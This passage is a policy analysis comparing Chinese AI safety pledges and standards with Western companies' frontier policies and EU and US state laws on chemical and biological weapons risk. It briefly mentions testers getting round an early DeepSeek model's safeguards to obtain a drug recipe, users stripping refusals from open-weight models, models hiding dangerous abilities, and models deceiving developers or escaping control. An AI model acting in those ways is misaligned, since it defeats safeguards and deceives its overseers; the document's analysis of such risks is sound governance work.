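CAICT reports that the companies disclosed 43 practices among them. If every company had described one practice for each of the pledge's six commitments, there would have been 108. The disclosures include the structure of safety teams, risk management plans, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency procedures. These are useful, but they only describe how the companies are organised and what methods they use. CAICT doesn't mention any test results among the disclosures.

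CAICT's examples of good practice show which risks the companies have focused on. It praises Alibaba for managing risk throughout a product's life in four areas: personal information, content, model security and intellectual property. Its example for frontier risks, the next item in the same passage, is OpenAI's policy on CBRN threats. When CAICT recommends checking whether a model is hiding dangerous abilities in chemistry and biology, it cites Apollo Research, a British organisation.

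The signatories' technical work in the report is also about dangers other than weapons. Tencent has a tool that looks for security flaws in AI software, iFlytek checks the code of its training platform, and an Ant Group company says it can detect face-swapping fraud with more than 98% accuracy. China Mobile has issued internal guidelines on AI risks. CAICT chose these examples for an industry report with chapters on finance, medicine, transport, energy and telecommunications, so a company may well have done work on weapons misuse that CAICT had no reason to include. Still, a report on AI safety would have been a natural place to mention any biological tests by a Chinese developer.

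CAICT acknowledges that in large companies the AI safety team usually belongs to one business department, while managing an AI system involves research, IT and legal staff across the whole group. Its report describes this as a small department struggling to move a large corporation (小部门难以撬动大集团). A company can therefore keep its promise to set up a safety team without giving that team enough power to delay a product.

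The report also says companies have difficulty estimating how likely some harms are, such as the use of AI for biological and chemical weapons. This is a fair point but not a good reason to skip testing, because a developer can measure whether its model answers hard questions about pathogens without knowing how many terrorists might ask them.

By January 2026, nobody had systematically checked the companies' disclosures, so the 43 practices are still the companies' own claims. In its report that month, CAICT still described the testing it had promised as a future step that could "ensure the truthfulness" (确保……真实性) of what companies disclose.

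### The alliance's benchmark

CAICT and the Alliance do test models in another project, the AI Safety Benchmark. CAICT says the benchmark had over 500,000 test inputs on content safety at the end of 2024. In its later report, CAICT counts more than a million items of test data, over 20 attack methods and more than 30 kinds of safety problem. More than 30 organisations had joined the work.

The benchmark's questions on hazardous chemicals could be relevant to weapons, but most illegal chemistry is unrelated to weapons of mass destruction. An updated 2025 version has five parts, covering content, protective measures, applications, scenarios and frontier risks. CAICT doesn't say in its January 2026 report whether the part on frontier risks covers biology or chemistry.

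CAICT doesn't report the models' safety scores there either, though it has published general results for unnamed models on another subject. In its own tests, language models gave false information in more than 10% of answers, and models that also handle images did so in more than 30%. Even a similar anonymous figure for dangerous chemistry would show whether Chinese models as a group had a problem.

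### How outsiders rate the companies' disclosure

In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) placed Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud well behind the three best companies. It found "major gaps" in their safety frameworks and in what they disclosed about their risk assessments. It also criticised their governance, including their whistleblower policies.

The American companies xAI and Meta were in the same lower group, although both had signed the Seoul commitments and published frontier policies. Weak disclosure therefore isn't limited to Chinese companies. The institute also saw promising recent steps at some companies in the group.

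A company's disclosure rating does not show how dangerous its models are. A company may test carefully but publish little, or it may publish alarming results. Poor disclosure mainly means that outsiders have to run their own tests, which is at least possible with Chinese open-weight models.

### What a test of weapons knowledge has to measure

Evaluators of a model's chemical or biological risk can measure how much useful knowledge it has, or how often it refuses to share that knowledge. These measures can rank two models' safety in opposite order. For example, a model that answers 80% of a set of difficult virology questions correctly and refuses 99% of openly dangerous requests is probably safer as a hosted chatbot than one that scores 40% and 70%. If the developers publish both models' weights, the first is more worrying, because users can remove its refusals and its knowledge remains.

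Refusal results are therefore less important than results on hazardous knowledge for DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, which all publish their models' weights. The Chinese filing tests measure refusal. To judge a released model, a reader would want to know the exact version, its score on hazardous knowledge with refusals removed, and the score of an expert or an already available model on the same questions.

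Single examples of bad answers are much weaker evidence. Singer mentions that testers had easily got round the safeguards of an early DeepSeek model, which reportedly gave one user a recipe for methamphetamine. This suggests that the model's refusals were fragile in January 2025. It is poor evidence about weapons misuse, because methamphetamine is a drug with well-known chemistry. Singer also doesn't say whether the recipe would have worked or how other models responded to the same request.

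Strict behaviour on one subject also does not show that a model is strict on others. In July 2025 the China Media Project asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 gave stock replies about government policy and named no programmes. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B recommended some and praised the government's work. The developers had clearly trained the models to be careful about politics, but that training does not teach a model which chemistry questions are dangerous.

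### Tests by Chinese laboratories and academics

The most relevant Chinese tests come from Shanghai AI Lab, which is state-backed. In July 2025, at the conference where CAICT presented the revised pledge, the lab and the consultancy Concordia AI published a detailed process for managing the risks of frontier AI, along with an analysis of Chinese and foreign models based on it. AI Frontiers calls this a significant step forward, because Chinese evaluators had previously paid little attention to CBRN weapons or to AI systems that deceive their users.

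The researchers used Inspect, a software tool from Britain's AI Security Institute, and chose risks and methods similar to those in British and American evaluations. This makes it easier for foreigners to repeat the tests and compare the results. But according to AI Frontiers, Chinese evaluation work is far less mature than American and British work.

Shanghai AI Lab also helped to present the revised Commitments, and it already had tests for the risks that the pledge leaves vague. CAICT could have asked signatories to run those tests and publish the scores. Results from a common set of tests would have been far more informative than 43 separate accounts of good practice.

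Chinese academics had begun studying the subject earlier. AI Safety in China lists three papers from 2024 on the dual-use risks of AI in science, all of them international collaborations. They covered the risks of AI agents that do scientific work, a benchmark for the safety of language models in chemistry, and how safely models behave across a range of scientific tasks. Concordia AI's database contained more than 40 Chinese safety evaluations of all kinds by the end of that year.

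At the end of 2024, Concordia AI counted 24 groups that regularly published on frontier safety, up from 11 in May. Only five of the 24 were company laboratories, and most of the rest were at universities. The count dates from the month in which the companies signed their promise to "vigorously advance" frontier safety research, so it is a useful baseline for that promise.

### Newer steps by DeepSeek and Moonshot

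The most concrete figures a Chinese developer has published so far are Moonshot's hacking scores, described earlier. They can't replace a test of biology or chemistry, because a model may be good at programming and know little about pathogens, or the reverse. They do show that a Chinese company can publish a before-and-after measurement of a dangerous ability, and Moonshot did so without being one of the original signatories.

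DeepSeek's December 2026 policy is closer to the Seoul promise because it sets a safety condition for publishing a frontier model's weights, which neither version of the Commitments does. The policy is narrower than the Seoul promise in one way, because DeepSeek compares a model with others on the market, while a Seoul threshold marks a level of risk that the company considers intolerable whatever its competitors have released.

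DeepSeek will have to test how much its models know about chemical and biological weapons in order to apply its policy to those threats. If it publishes the results, along with the model version and the comparison it used, outsiders will be able to check the safety margin of a model they can download.

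## How do the Chinese documents compare with Western developers' frontier policies?

DeepSeek's December 2026 policy makes a model's release depend on what it can do. Western developers have followed this principle since September 2023, when Anthropic published the first version of its policy. Anthropic calls its original commitments "if-then". If a model could help someone make a dangerous weapon, for example, the company should introduce stricter safeguards. TC260's Framework and the Commitments include several parts of this kind of rule, such as testing and risk management, but neither specifies what action to take in response to a particular finding about weapons.

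Four Western policies are the most useful for comparison. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has been in version 3.1 since April 2026. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is the second version of its policy, formerly called the Frontier AI Framework. Each policy covers only the company that wrote it, whereas TC260 addresses every developer in China.

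### Where the Western thresholds lie

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" whose scarcity currently holds back the development of new weapons. Anthropic has in mind a well-funded team that would otherwise need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists to develop a weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

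OpenAI also has two levels. It rates a model High if the model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the same person could do with the tools available in 2021. It rates a model Critical if the model can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or if it can run laboratory equipment and make a biological threat without human help.

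The fixed date matters because if OpenAI compared each new model with whatever was already on the market, the danger could grow a little every year without any single model appearing to add much. Anthropic's CB-2 has a similar baseline, the best AI models of 2023.

Meta starts from three outcomes it wants to prevent. The first is the spread of "known medium-impact biological or chemical weapons" to people with low or moderate skill. The other two are that skilled groups obtain high-impact weapons equivalent to known ones, or develop new biological weapons. Meta rates a model High if releasing it "could substantially contribute to any threat scenario" that leads to one of these outcomes. It rates a model Critical if merely continuing to develop it could do the same, or if releasing it would enable an otherwise impossible attack and Meta can't reduce that risk.

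Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a section on all four types of CBRN weapons. It sets "critical capability levels", the points at which a model without safeguards "may pose heightened risk of severe harm" (Flynn, King and Dragan 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). In April 2026, Google DeepMind added lower "tracked" levels in certain areas. When a model reaches one, the company assesses it and applies safeguards in proportion to the risk, according to the newsletter summary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

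Sorting the other three companies' thresholds by attacker and weapon reveals a gap.

| | Known weapons | New weapons |
|---|---|---|
| People with basic training | Anthropic's CB-1, OpenAI's High, Meta's first outcome | None |
| Skilled or well-funded groups | Meta's second outcome | Anthropic's CB-2, OpenAI's Critical, Meta's third outcome |

Only Meta has a threshold for skilled people trying to make a known weapon. In one of its scenarios, such a group upgrades a weaker agent to match the worst existing ones, which is close to the danger that the biologist Harald König ranks first. A model that greatly helped trained scientists but not beginners could stay below both of Anthropic's thresholds and both of OpenAI's.

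TC260 covers more kinds of weapon than most of these policies do. Meta has thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons, and so does Anthropic, which had a CBRN threshold in 2025. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research in April 2025. It explained that the expertise needed to build a working nuclear weapon is classified, that fissile material and equipment are hard to get, and that nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. It still trains its models to refuse dangerous questions about such weapons. None of the four companies has a category for missiles.

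OpenAI's reasons are good and would also apply to a Chinese company. Without access to secrets, a private developer can follow TC260's advice to keep nuclear weapons data out of training, but it would struggle to design a reliable test of whether its model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The gap in chemical weapons testing is less excusable. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because biological weapons could do more harm, and it also uses the results as its indicator for chemical risk. A model that was strong in chemistry but weak in biology might therefore get too low a risk rating.

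### Element by element

The column for TC260 rests on the measures in the 2024 edition of the Framework.

| | TC260's Framework | The Commitments | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat described | Nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons | No weapon named | Chemical and biological weapons | Biological and chemical weapons; nuclear and radiological under study | CBRN weapons | Chemical and biological weapons |
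| Threshold | None | "Baselines" that each company sets | CB-1 and CB-2 | High and Critical | Critical capability levels, with lower tracked levels in some areas | High and Critical |
| Required test | Regular testing, with no set subject | Red-teaming before release, with no set subject | Evaluations of dangerous abilities, with no fixed method | Automated tests before each covered release, then deeper ones if needed | Early-warning evaluations | Tests of the model without its safeguards |
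| Safeguard triggered | None; general advice to filter data and trace use | Whatever the company chooses | Filters on questions and answers, access controls, continuous attempts to break them | Safeguards against misuse that meet a "High" standard | Measures that a safety case shows to be adequate | Whatever lowers the risk to "moderate or lower" |
| Protection of weights | None tied to weapons | General infrastructure security | Security controls, mainly against opportunistic theft | Security controls that meet a "High" standard | "Security Level 2+" | Tighter access controls |
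| Condition for stopping | None | None | None tied to the weapons thresholds | High: no release without adequate safeguards. Critical: halt development until standards exist | Review before launch | High: no release without adequate safeguards. Critical: no development unless the risk is acceptable |
| Outside review | No review of weapons tests | None mentioned | If the company's trustees ask, or for some models that automate AI research | When OpenAI thinks it warranted and finds it feasible | None in the company's announcement | "Where appropriate" |
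| Publication | No duty to publish test reports | Safety measures and model risks, in general terms | A Risk Report every three to six months | Results for major releases | A section of the policy deals with disclosure | A report with each frontier release |

The biggest difference between the tests is that the Chinese filing tests mostly measure refusals, while OpenAI's and Meta's measure knowledge. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker may find a way past the refusals, and treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Meta also tests without safeguards, and it hides some tests from the teams that train the model so that they can't train it to pass them. If Meta might publish the weights, it first trains the model further on the dangerous subject, as an attacker could.

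Anthropic is much less definite, saying it can't yet specify in detail, in advance, which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Its staff can therefore replace a test that has become too easy for models, but outsiders have no fixed standard for checking the result.

TC260 asks developers to remove weapons data before training, a safeguard that the Western lists for weapons don't emphasize. Anthropic's list consists of filters on what users ask and what the model answers, controls on who may bypass those filters, and searches for weaknesses in them. Meta's is mainly about refusals. Removing the data has an advantage for open-weight models, because users can strip out refusals more easily than they can add knowledge the model never had.

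For models that stay on a company's servers, the equivalent danger is theft of the weights. Western companies measure their protection on RAND's scale of security levels, which runs from 1 to 5. Google DeepMind's new standard builds on level 2 and adds measures against insiders and well-funded criminals. Anthropic thinks a model above CB-2 would probably need protection close to level 4, but it only recommends this for the industry and doesn't promise to reach it alone. Meta's wording for Critical models, its most dangerous category, is weaker still. It promises to prevent theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable", so cost can be a reason to do less.

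### One dangerous model under six sets of rules

Suppose a developer is about to launch a chatbot and plans to publish its weights. In the last round of tests, people with a basic science education get much further towards a known biological weapon with the model's help than they get without it.

Under TC260's Framework, the developer should have removed sensitive weapons data before training, so the finding suggests that its filter failed or that it never had one. TC260 asks for regular tests and detailed reports but not for a test of this kind, so the developer found the problem only by doing more than TC260 advises. Under the Framework, the developer should now limit the service and prepare to trace how people use it. The risk would surely deserve one of the top two grades, "major" or "extremely serious", but neither grade is known to require delaying the launch. The testers and their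 managers would know about the finding, but a regulator might not, because TC260 asks companies to report safety incidents, and a bad test result before launch probably doesn't count as one.

If the developer has signed the Commitments, its named safety leader and specialist team have to deal with the result. They could add a weak filter and publish the weights with a warning without breaking the pledge. CAICT would learn more only if the company chose to describe the case in its next disclosure.

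At Anthropic, the finding would mean that the model had reached CB-1. The company would have to give it protections at least as strong as the ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections it already uses for such models. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approves deployment decisions. If the model were significantly more capable than any Anthropic had already analysed publicly, the company would have to publish an analysis when it released the model. Otherwise the finding could wait for the next Risk Report. The board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body of trustees that helps oversee the company) and at least 200 employees would see the full report, and the public would see an edited version.

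Anthropic's promise about ASL-3 leaves it room to weaken its safeguards. When the company describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, it commits either to follow that description or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". So if the filters for a new model weren't ready, Anthropic could in principle launch with weaker ones and say so afterwards. Such a launch would be embarrassing, because the company also says it should try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk, but no clause on weapons requires a delay.

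OpenAI's procedure has more steps. Its staff send the test results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, which would probably rate the model High. Staff then write a second report on the safeguards, and the group recommends whether to release the model. OpenAI's leadership, overseen by a board committee, can accept or reject the recommendation. The company may not release the model until the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, though it can keep developing it under tighter security. When it releases the model, it must publish the scope and results of the tests, the safeguards, and its reasons for the release.

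At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk would rate the model High based on what it can do without safeguards. They could release it only with strong evidence that the safeguards withstand attack and reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". Meta would publish the finding in a "preparedness report" around the time of launch, possibly with parts removed.

If Google DeepMind judged that the model had reached the critical level, it would have to review a safety case before the external launch. A safety case is a detailed argument that the company has reduced a risk to a manageable level. Flynn and colleagues don't say who outside the company would see it.

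The plan to publish the weights would be very hard to justify under OpenAI's and Meta's policies, although neither bans open release. OpenAI treats releasing weights as a change that can require a new assessment, and Meta assumes that people who download a model will retrain it. The developer would have to show that its safeguards survive retraining, which is very hard if they consist of training the model to refuse harmful requests. Under DeepSeek's policy, the developer could publish the weights if people could already download a model that was stronger in biology.

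If the developer instead abandons the launch and keeps the model for its own researchers, outsiders might never hear about it, even under the Western policies. OpenAI's duty to publish applies to major deployments. Anthropic has to report on models it uses only internally if they pose greater risks of sabotage or of automating AI research, so skill in biology alone wouldn't require a report. Meta, however, says it will regularly assess catastrophic risks from internal use and, "as appropriate", send a summary to the authorities.

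The main difference is in what developers must do between testing a model and launching it. OpenAI and Meta would first have to satisfy themselves that their safeguards worked and then publish their reasons, whereas a Chinese developer could follow the Framework and the Commitments exactly and launch in the same week as the test.

### How companies have applied their thresholds

OpenAI has rated models High in biology and chemistry since July 2025, beginning with ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer. It gave the rating and applied the safeguards as a precaution, without definite proof that a novice could make a weapon with the model's help. The randomised trial described earlier, which tested AI from about the same time, came out seven months later, too late to inform OpenAI's decision. If a company waits for evidence of that quality before applying safeguards, its model will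 have been in use for months by the time the evidence arrives.

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably passed the lower threshold, CB-1. The model could give specific, usable information that saved even experts considerable time, according to *CB Threat Models*, a page of notes on Anthropic's definitions. In September 2026, the company found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Opus 5.5 therefore needs the ASL-3 protections, but Anthropic does not have to extend them to a wider set of uses, as it plans to do for models that could help create new weapons.

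That finding depends on a definition that Anthropic had rewritten four months before. Until May 2026, CB-2 covered helping moderately resourced teams with expert support. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* explains that under the new version, the model has to be able to replace a world-class specialist. Anthropic called this a clarification, and Anthropic (2026) says that the new text tracks the danger better. It may, but on its face the new test is harder for a model to meet, and a reader can't tell whether Opus 5.5 would have met the old one.

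No company is known to have reached its highest biological threshold, so companies haven't yet had to apply their strictest rules on biology, but OpenAI has had to apply its equivalent rule on hacking. In August 2026 it suspected that its Astra model might be Critical for hacking. It paused one kind of training for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold and suspended many related research projects until they could meet a stricter security standard, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* and set out the stronger safeguards under which it would release the model.

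This is fairly good evidence that a written threshold can hold up work at a company with a strong commercial reason to continue. OpenAI acted on a suspicion, even though the new monitoring takes about 20% extra computing power, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. However, OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update its policy before any model reached a Critical level, its most dangerous class. It was still rewriting the policy in mid-August 2026, two weeks before it gave that rating to Astra, which was already waiting for release.

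### Companies that judge themselves

All three policies that name decision-makers choose people who work for the company. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. At Meta, the same two officials set a model's rating and decide whether to release it. These people know the models well, but they also stand to lose from a delay.

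The wording of their thresholds leaves Western developers a lot of discretion. Anthropic's threshold depends on the word "significantly", OpenAI's on "meaningful" and Meta's on "substantially". One critic complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it wasn't clear whether a model had to enable 0.01% of novices or all of them to reach OpenAI's High threshold. If 100,000 people with the right background wanted to try, the first figure would mean ten successes and the second 100,000. The same critic was not very worried about biological misuse of hosted models, because a company would probably notice small cases before large ones and could then withdraw the model. That argument is more convincing for chemical attacks than for an infectious disease, and it doesn't apply to models whose weights have been published.

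Meta gives numbers for its safeguards, and they are surprisingly low. As an illustration, it says that a model above "moderate" risk should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on the BioTIER set of biological questions, and at least 40% of the time when the tester uses typical tricks to get round its refusals. A model could therefore meet the second target while giving unsafe answers 60% of the time. The Chinese filing standard requires a 95% refusal rate on its own set of forbidden questions. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the Chinese questions don't have to cover weapons and the test involves no such tricks, while a legitimate biologist may have reason to ask some of Meta's questions. Meta also says that it may raise its figures where the risk is greater, but they are still hard to reconcile with its aim of "reliable refusal".

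Companies can also rewrite their policies whenever they like. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since 2023, five of them in 2026. The most important change came in February 2026. The spring 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed Anthropic to deploy a model that had passed a threshold only once the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic's list of changes describes the old promise as one "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The current policy requires Anthropic to delay only models that could automate AI research, and only when Anthropic has a clear lead or all its serious competitors have strong safety measures.

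Anthropic argues in its defence that one company can't control the overall danger. It says that if it stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations, and points out that it has always been free to pause.

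This is a reasonable argument against halting all development, but a weaker one against delaying a single release. If a comparable model is already available with poor safeguards, an attacker can use that one, and holding back a second model achieves little. But releasing the first model that can help novices make a weapon would create the danger. Anthropic accepts this reasoning for AI research, where it promises to delay if it is clearly ahead. It makes no such promise for weapons, although the case for making one is at least as strong.

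OpenAI has a similar escape clause. If a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must rigorously confirm that the release meets this description, announce the change, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more cautious than the competitor. These conditions are substantive, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. A Chinese open-weight release could trigger the clause, so weak Chinese rules may eventually lead OpenAI to loosen its safeguards too.

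Outside checks are growing slowly. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes the first stage of a scheme in which four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, examine its models from inside the company, and sets out rules on access, conflicts of interest and publication. They study how models behave, how well safeguards work and how the company monitors its systems. This could cover safeguards against weapons misuse, but it isn't the same as an independent test of how much a model knows about pathogens. Anthropic pays for a yearly outside review of whether it followed its own procedures, which is useful but doesn't assess whether its decisions were right.

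Anthropic and OpenAI both say the remedy is common rules. Anthropic wants third parties to decide which developers must make a case for their models' safety and whether that case is good enough, and wants countries to harmonise their standards. OpenAI argues that shared limits would let developers be careful without falling behind, and cites the competitive disadvantage of its own pause in September 2026, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI's first proposed limit concerns whether a developer can reliably monitor a model, which has little to do with weapons.

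China is better placed than these companies to solve that problem, at least within its own borders. A TC260 standard with a weapons threshold would apply to DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot alike, so none would lose ground to the others by obeying it. The Western companies have worked out much of what such a standard would need to contain, but they cannot impose it on each other.

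## How do China's rules compare with European and American law?

Chinese regulators check public chatbots before launch, mainly for content, and the tests need not include questions about weapons. The European Union and three American states don't approve models before launch, but they require the largest developers to address the weapons risk. The EU requires these developers to test for the risk and reduce it, while California, New York and Illinois mostly require them to write, publish and follow a frontier policy. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), most risk management remains voluntary, and only "a few jurisdictions" have begun to make it a legal requirement.

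### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose models on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can add models below that threshold, for example because they have very many users. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will.

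The EU AI Act mentions weapons in its preamble but not in its definition of systemic risk. The definition covers "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security" and other interests, if the effects can spread widely. In the preamble, recital 110 lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and the danger that AI will make it easier to develop, acquire or use weapons. The European Commission also gave "lowering barriers for the development of chemical or biological weapons" as an example of a systemic risk, in a press release quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

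Article 55 of the Act requires developers of these models to evaluate them, including by red-teaming, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

The Act doesn't specify which tests to run. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) fills in much of the detail in its chapter on safety and security. The Code is voluntary. Its chairs describe it on artificialintelligenceact.eu as a tool for complying with the Act, so a developer that doesn't sign must still meet Article 55 and show its compliance in another way.

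Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice have to examine at least four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, compares this list with a Chinese classification that uses much broader groups, such as "real-world risks". Unlike the Code, TC260's advice on testing doesn't require developers to ask about weapons.

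For a new model, a signatory goes through roughly these steps:

1. It writes a frontier policy and shares it with the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI. The policy must define levels of risk in terms of what a model can do, including at least one level that the model hasn't reached.
2. It works out how the model could contribute to each of the four risks and tests the relevant abilities, normally with outside evaluators as well as its own staff.
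3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again, repeating this until they are, as *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, explains.
4. It gives the AI Office a report on the model, including its reasons for going ahead, by the time of launch or in some cases up to 15 working days later.
5. It keeps watching for problems and reports serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

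The third step amounts to a promise not to release a model that is too dangerous. Neither TC260's Framework nor the Commitments contain such a promise. But the developer sets its own levels and decides whether its model has reached them, much as OpenAI and Meta do under their own policies. The AI Office receives the report too late to decide whether the model can be released. The public may see less than the Office does, because signatories have to publish summaries only if doing so helps to assess or reduce the risk. Even so, CSET calls the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

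The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, or have the model withdrawn or recalled. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The powers are only a few months old, so it is too early to tell how strictly the Commission will use them.

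### Three states with one definition

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026, and its main duties begin in 2028. All three laws apply to "frontier models", which take more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold. The heaviest duties apply to developers that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

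California, New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk in nearly the same words. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the Californian law, defines it as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have given "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. The same list appears in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

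This definition is more precise than anything in the Chinese documents, but it is also narrow. It leaves out missiles and any information that people can already find "in a substantially similar form" outside an AI model. TC260 worried in 2025 about models absorbing "foundational knowledge" of weapons, but under these states' laws a chatbot that repeats a textbook would not count as a catastrophic risk. The definition is harder to apply to a model that combines a hundred public papers into one clear procedure. Its developer could argue that the information was already public, and a court would have to decide whether the papers were "substantially similar" to the answer.

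A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier policy, which the laws call a frontier AI framework. The policy must describe how the developer sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside testers and protects unreleased model weights. When the developer launches a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

None of the three laws prescribes a weapons test, but a large developer could hardly comply without assessing weapons risk. Its policy must cover catastrophic risk, and the definition of that term lists CBRN assistance first. The developer can choose how it tests and how much risk it will tolerate.

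The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the Californian law doesn't require developers to reduce a catastrophic risk. The group is right that the law sets no minimum, but a company that promises safeguards in its policy has to provide them, and California can fine it if it doesn't. The larger weakness is that the company can rewrite the promise, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its general promise to hold back models without adequate safeguards in February 2026, and nothing in the text appears to forbid such a change.

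New York nearly adopted a stricter law. The version its legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required a safety protocol with specified protections and detailed testing procedures, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Amendments signed in March 2026 brought the law closer to California's and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Two months later, a state senator introduced a bill to set minimum standards for frontier policies and prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk" (New York State Senate, 2026), which suggests that the amended law does not already do this.

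### What the states learn

None of the three states treats an alarming test result as a reportable incident. Their "critical safety incidents" are mostly events that have already caused harm, although they also include some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The theft of a dangerous model's weights counts only if it leads to injury or death. The EU's Code is stricter on theft, which it treats as a serious incident that the developer must report within five days.

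New York and Illinois require incident reports within 72 hours, and California requires them within 15 days. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

State officials can still learn about a dangerous model in other ways. Large developers must send them a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. So if a company found that a model could help novices make a weapon, and let only its own researchers use it instead of launching it, officials might find out, but the public would not. California also protects employees responsible for assessing these risks if they warn the attorney general of a "specific and substantial danger" to public safety.

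Illinois adds an annual audit from 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a significant step beyond the other two states. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of the published documents. In the Senate's text of the bill, the developer can require the auditor to read them at the developer's premises without taking notes. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

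The audit checks whether a company followed the law and its own policy, not whether the policy was good enough. The yearly review that Anthropic already pays for has the same limit. If a policy set the threshold for biological weapons far too high, an auditor could still truthfully report that the company had complied. Akerman, a law firm, compares the Illinois law to securities regulation, which makes companies disclose facts and leaves the public to judge them. Auditors will also be hard to find. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that financial auditors may not understand AI safety, and that AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence.

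### Federal policy in the United States

The US federal government relies on voluntary arrangements. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, it can examine the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before their release, but only if the developer agrees (Newsday, 2026). This review is the nearest American equivalent to China's check before launch, and outsiders know little about it. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to President Trump asking him to publish the framework for these reviews.

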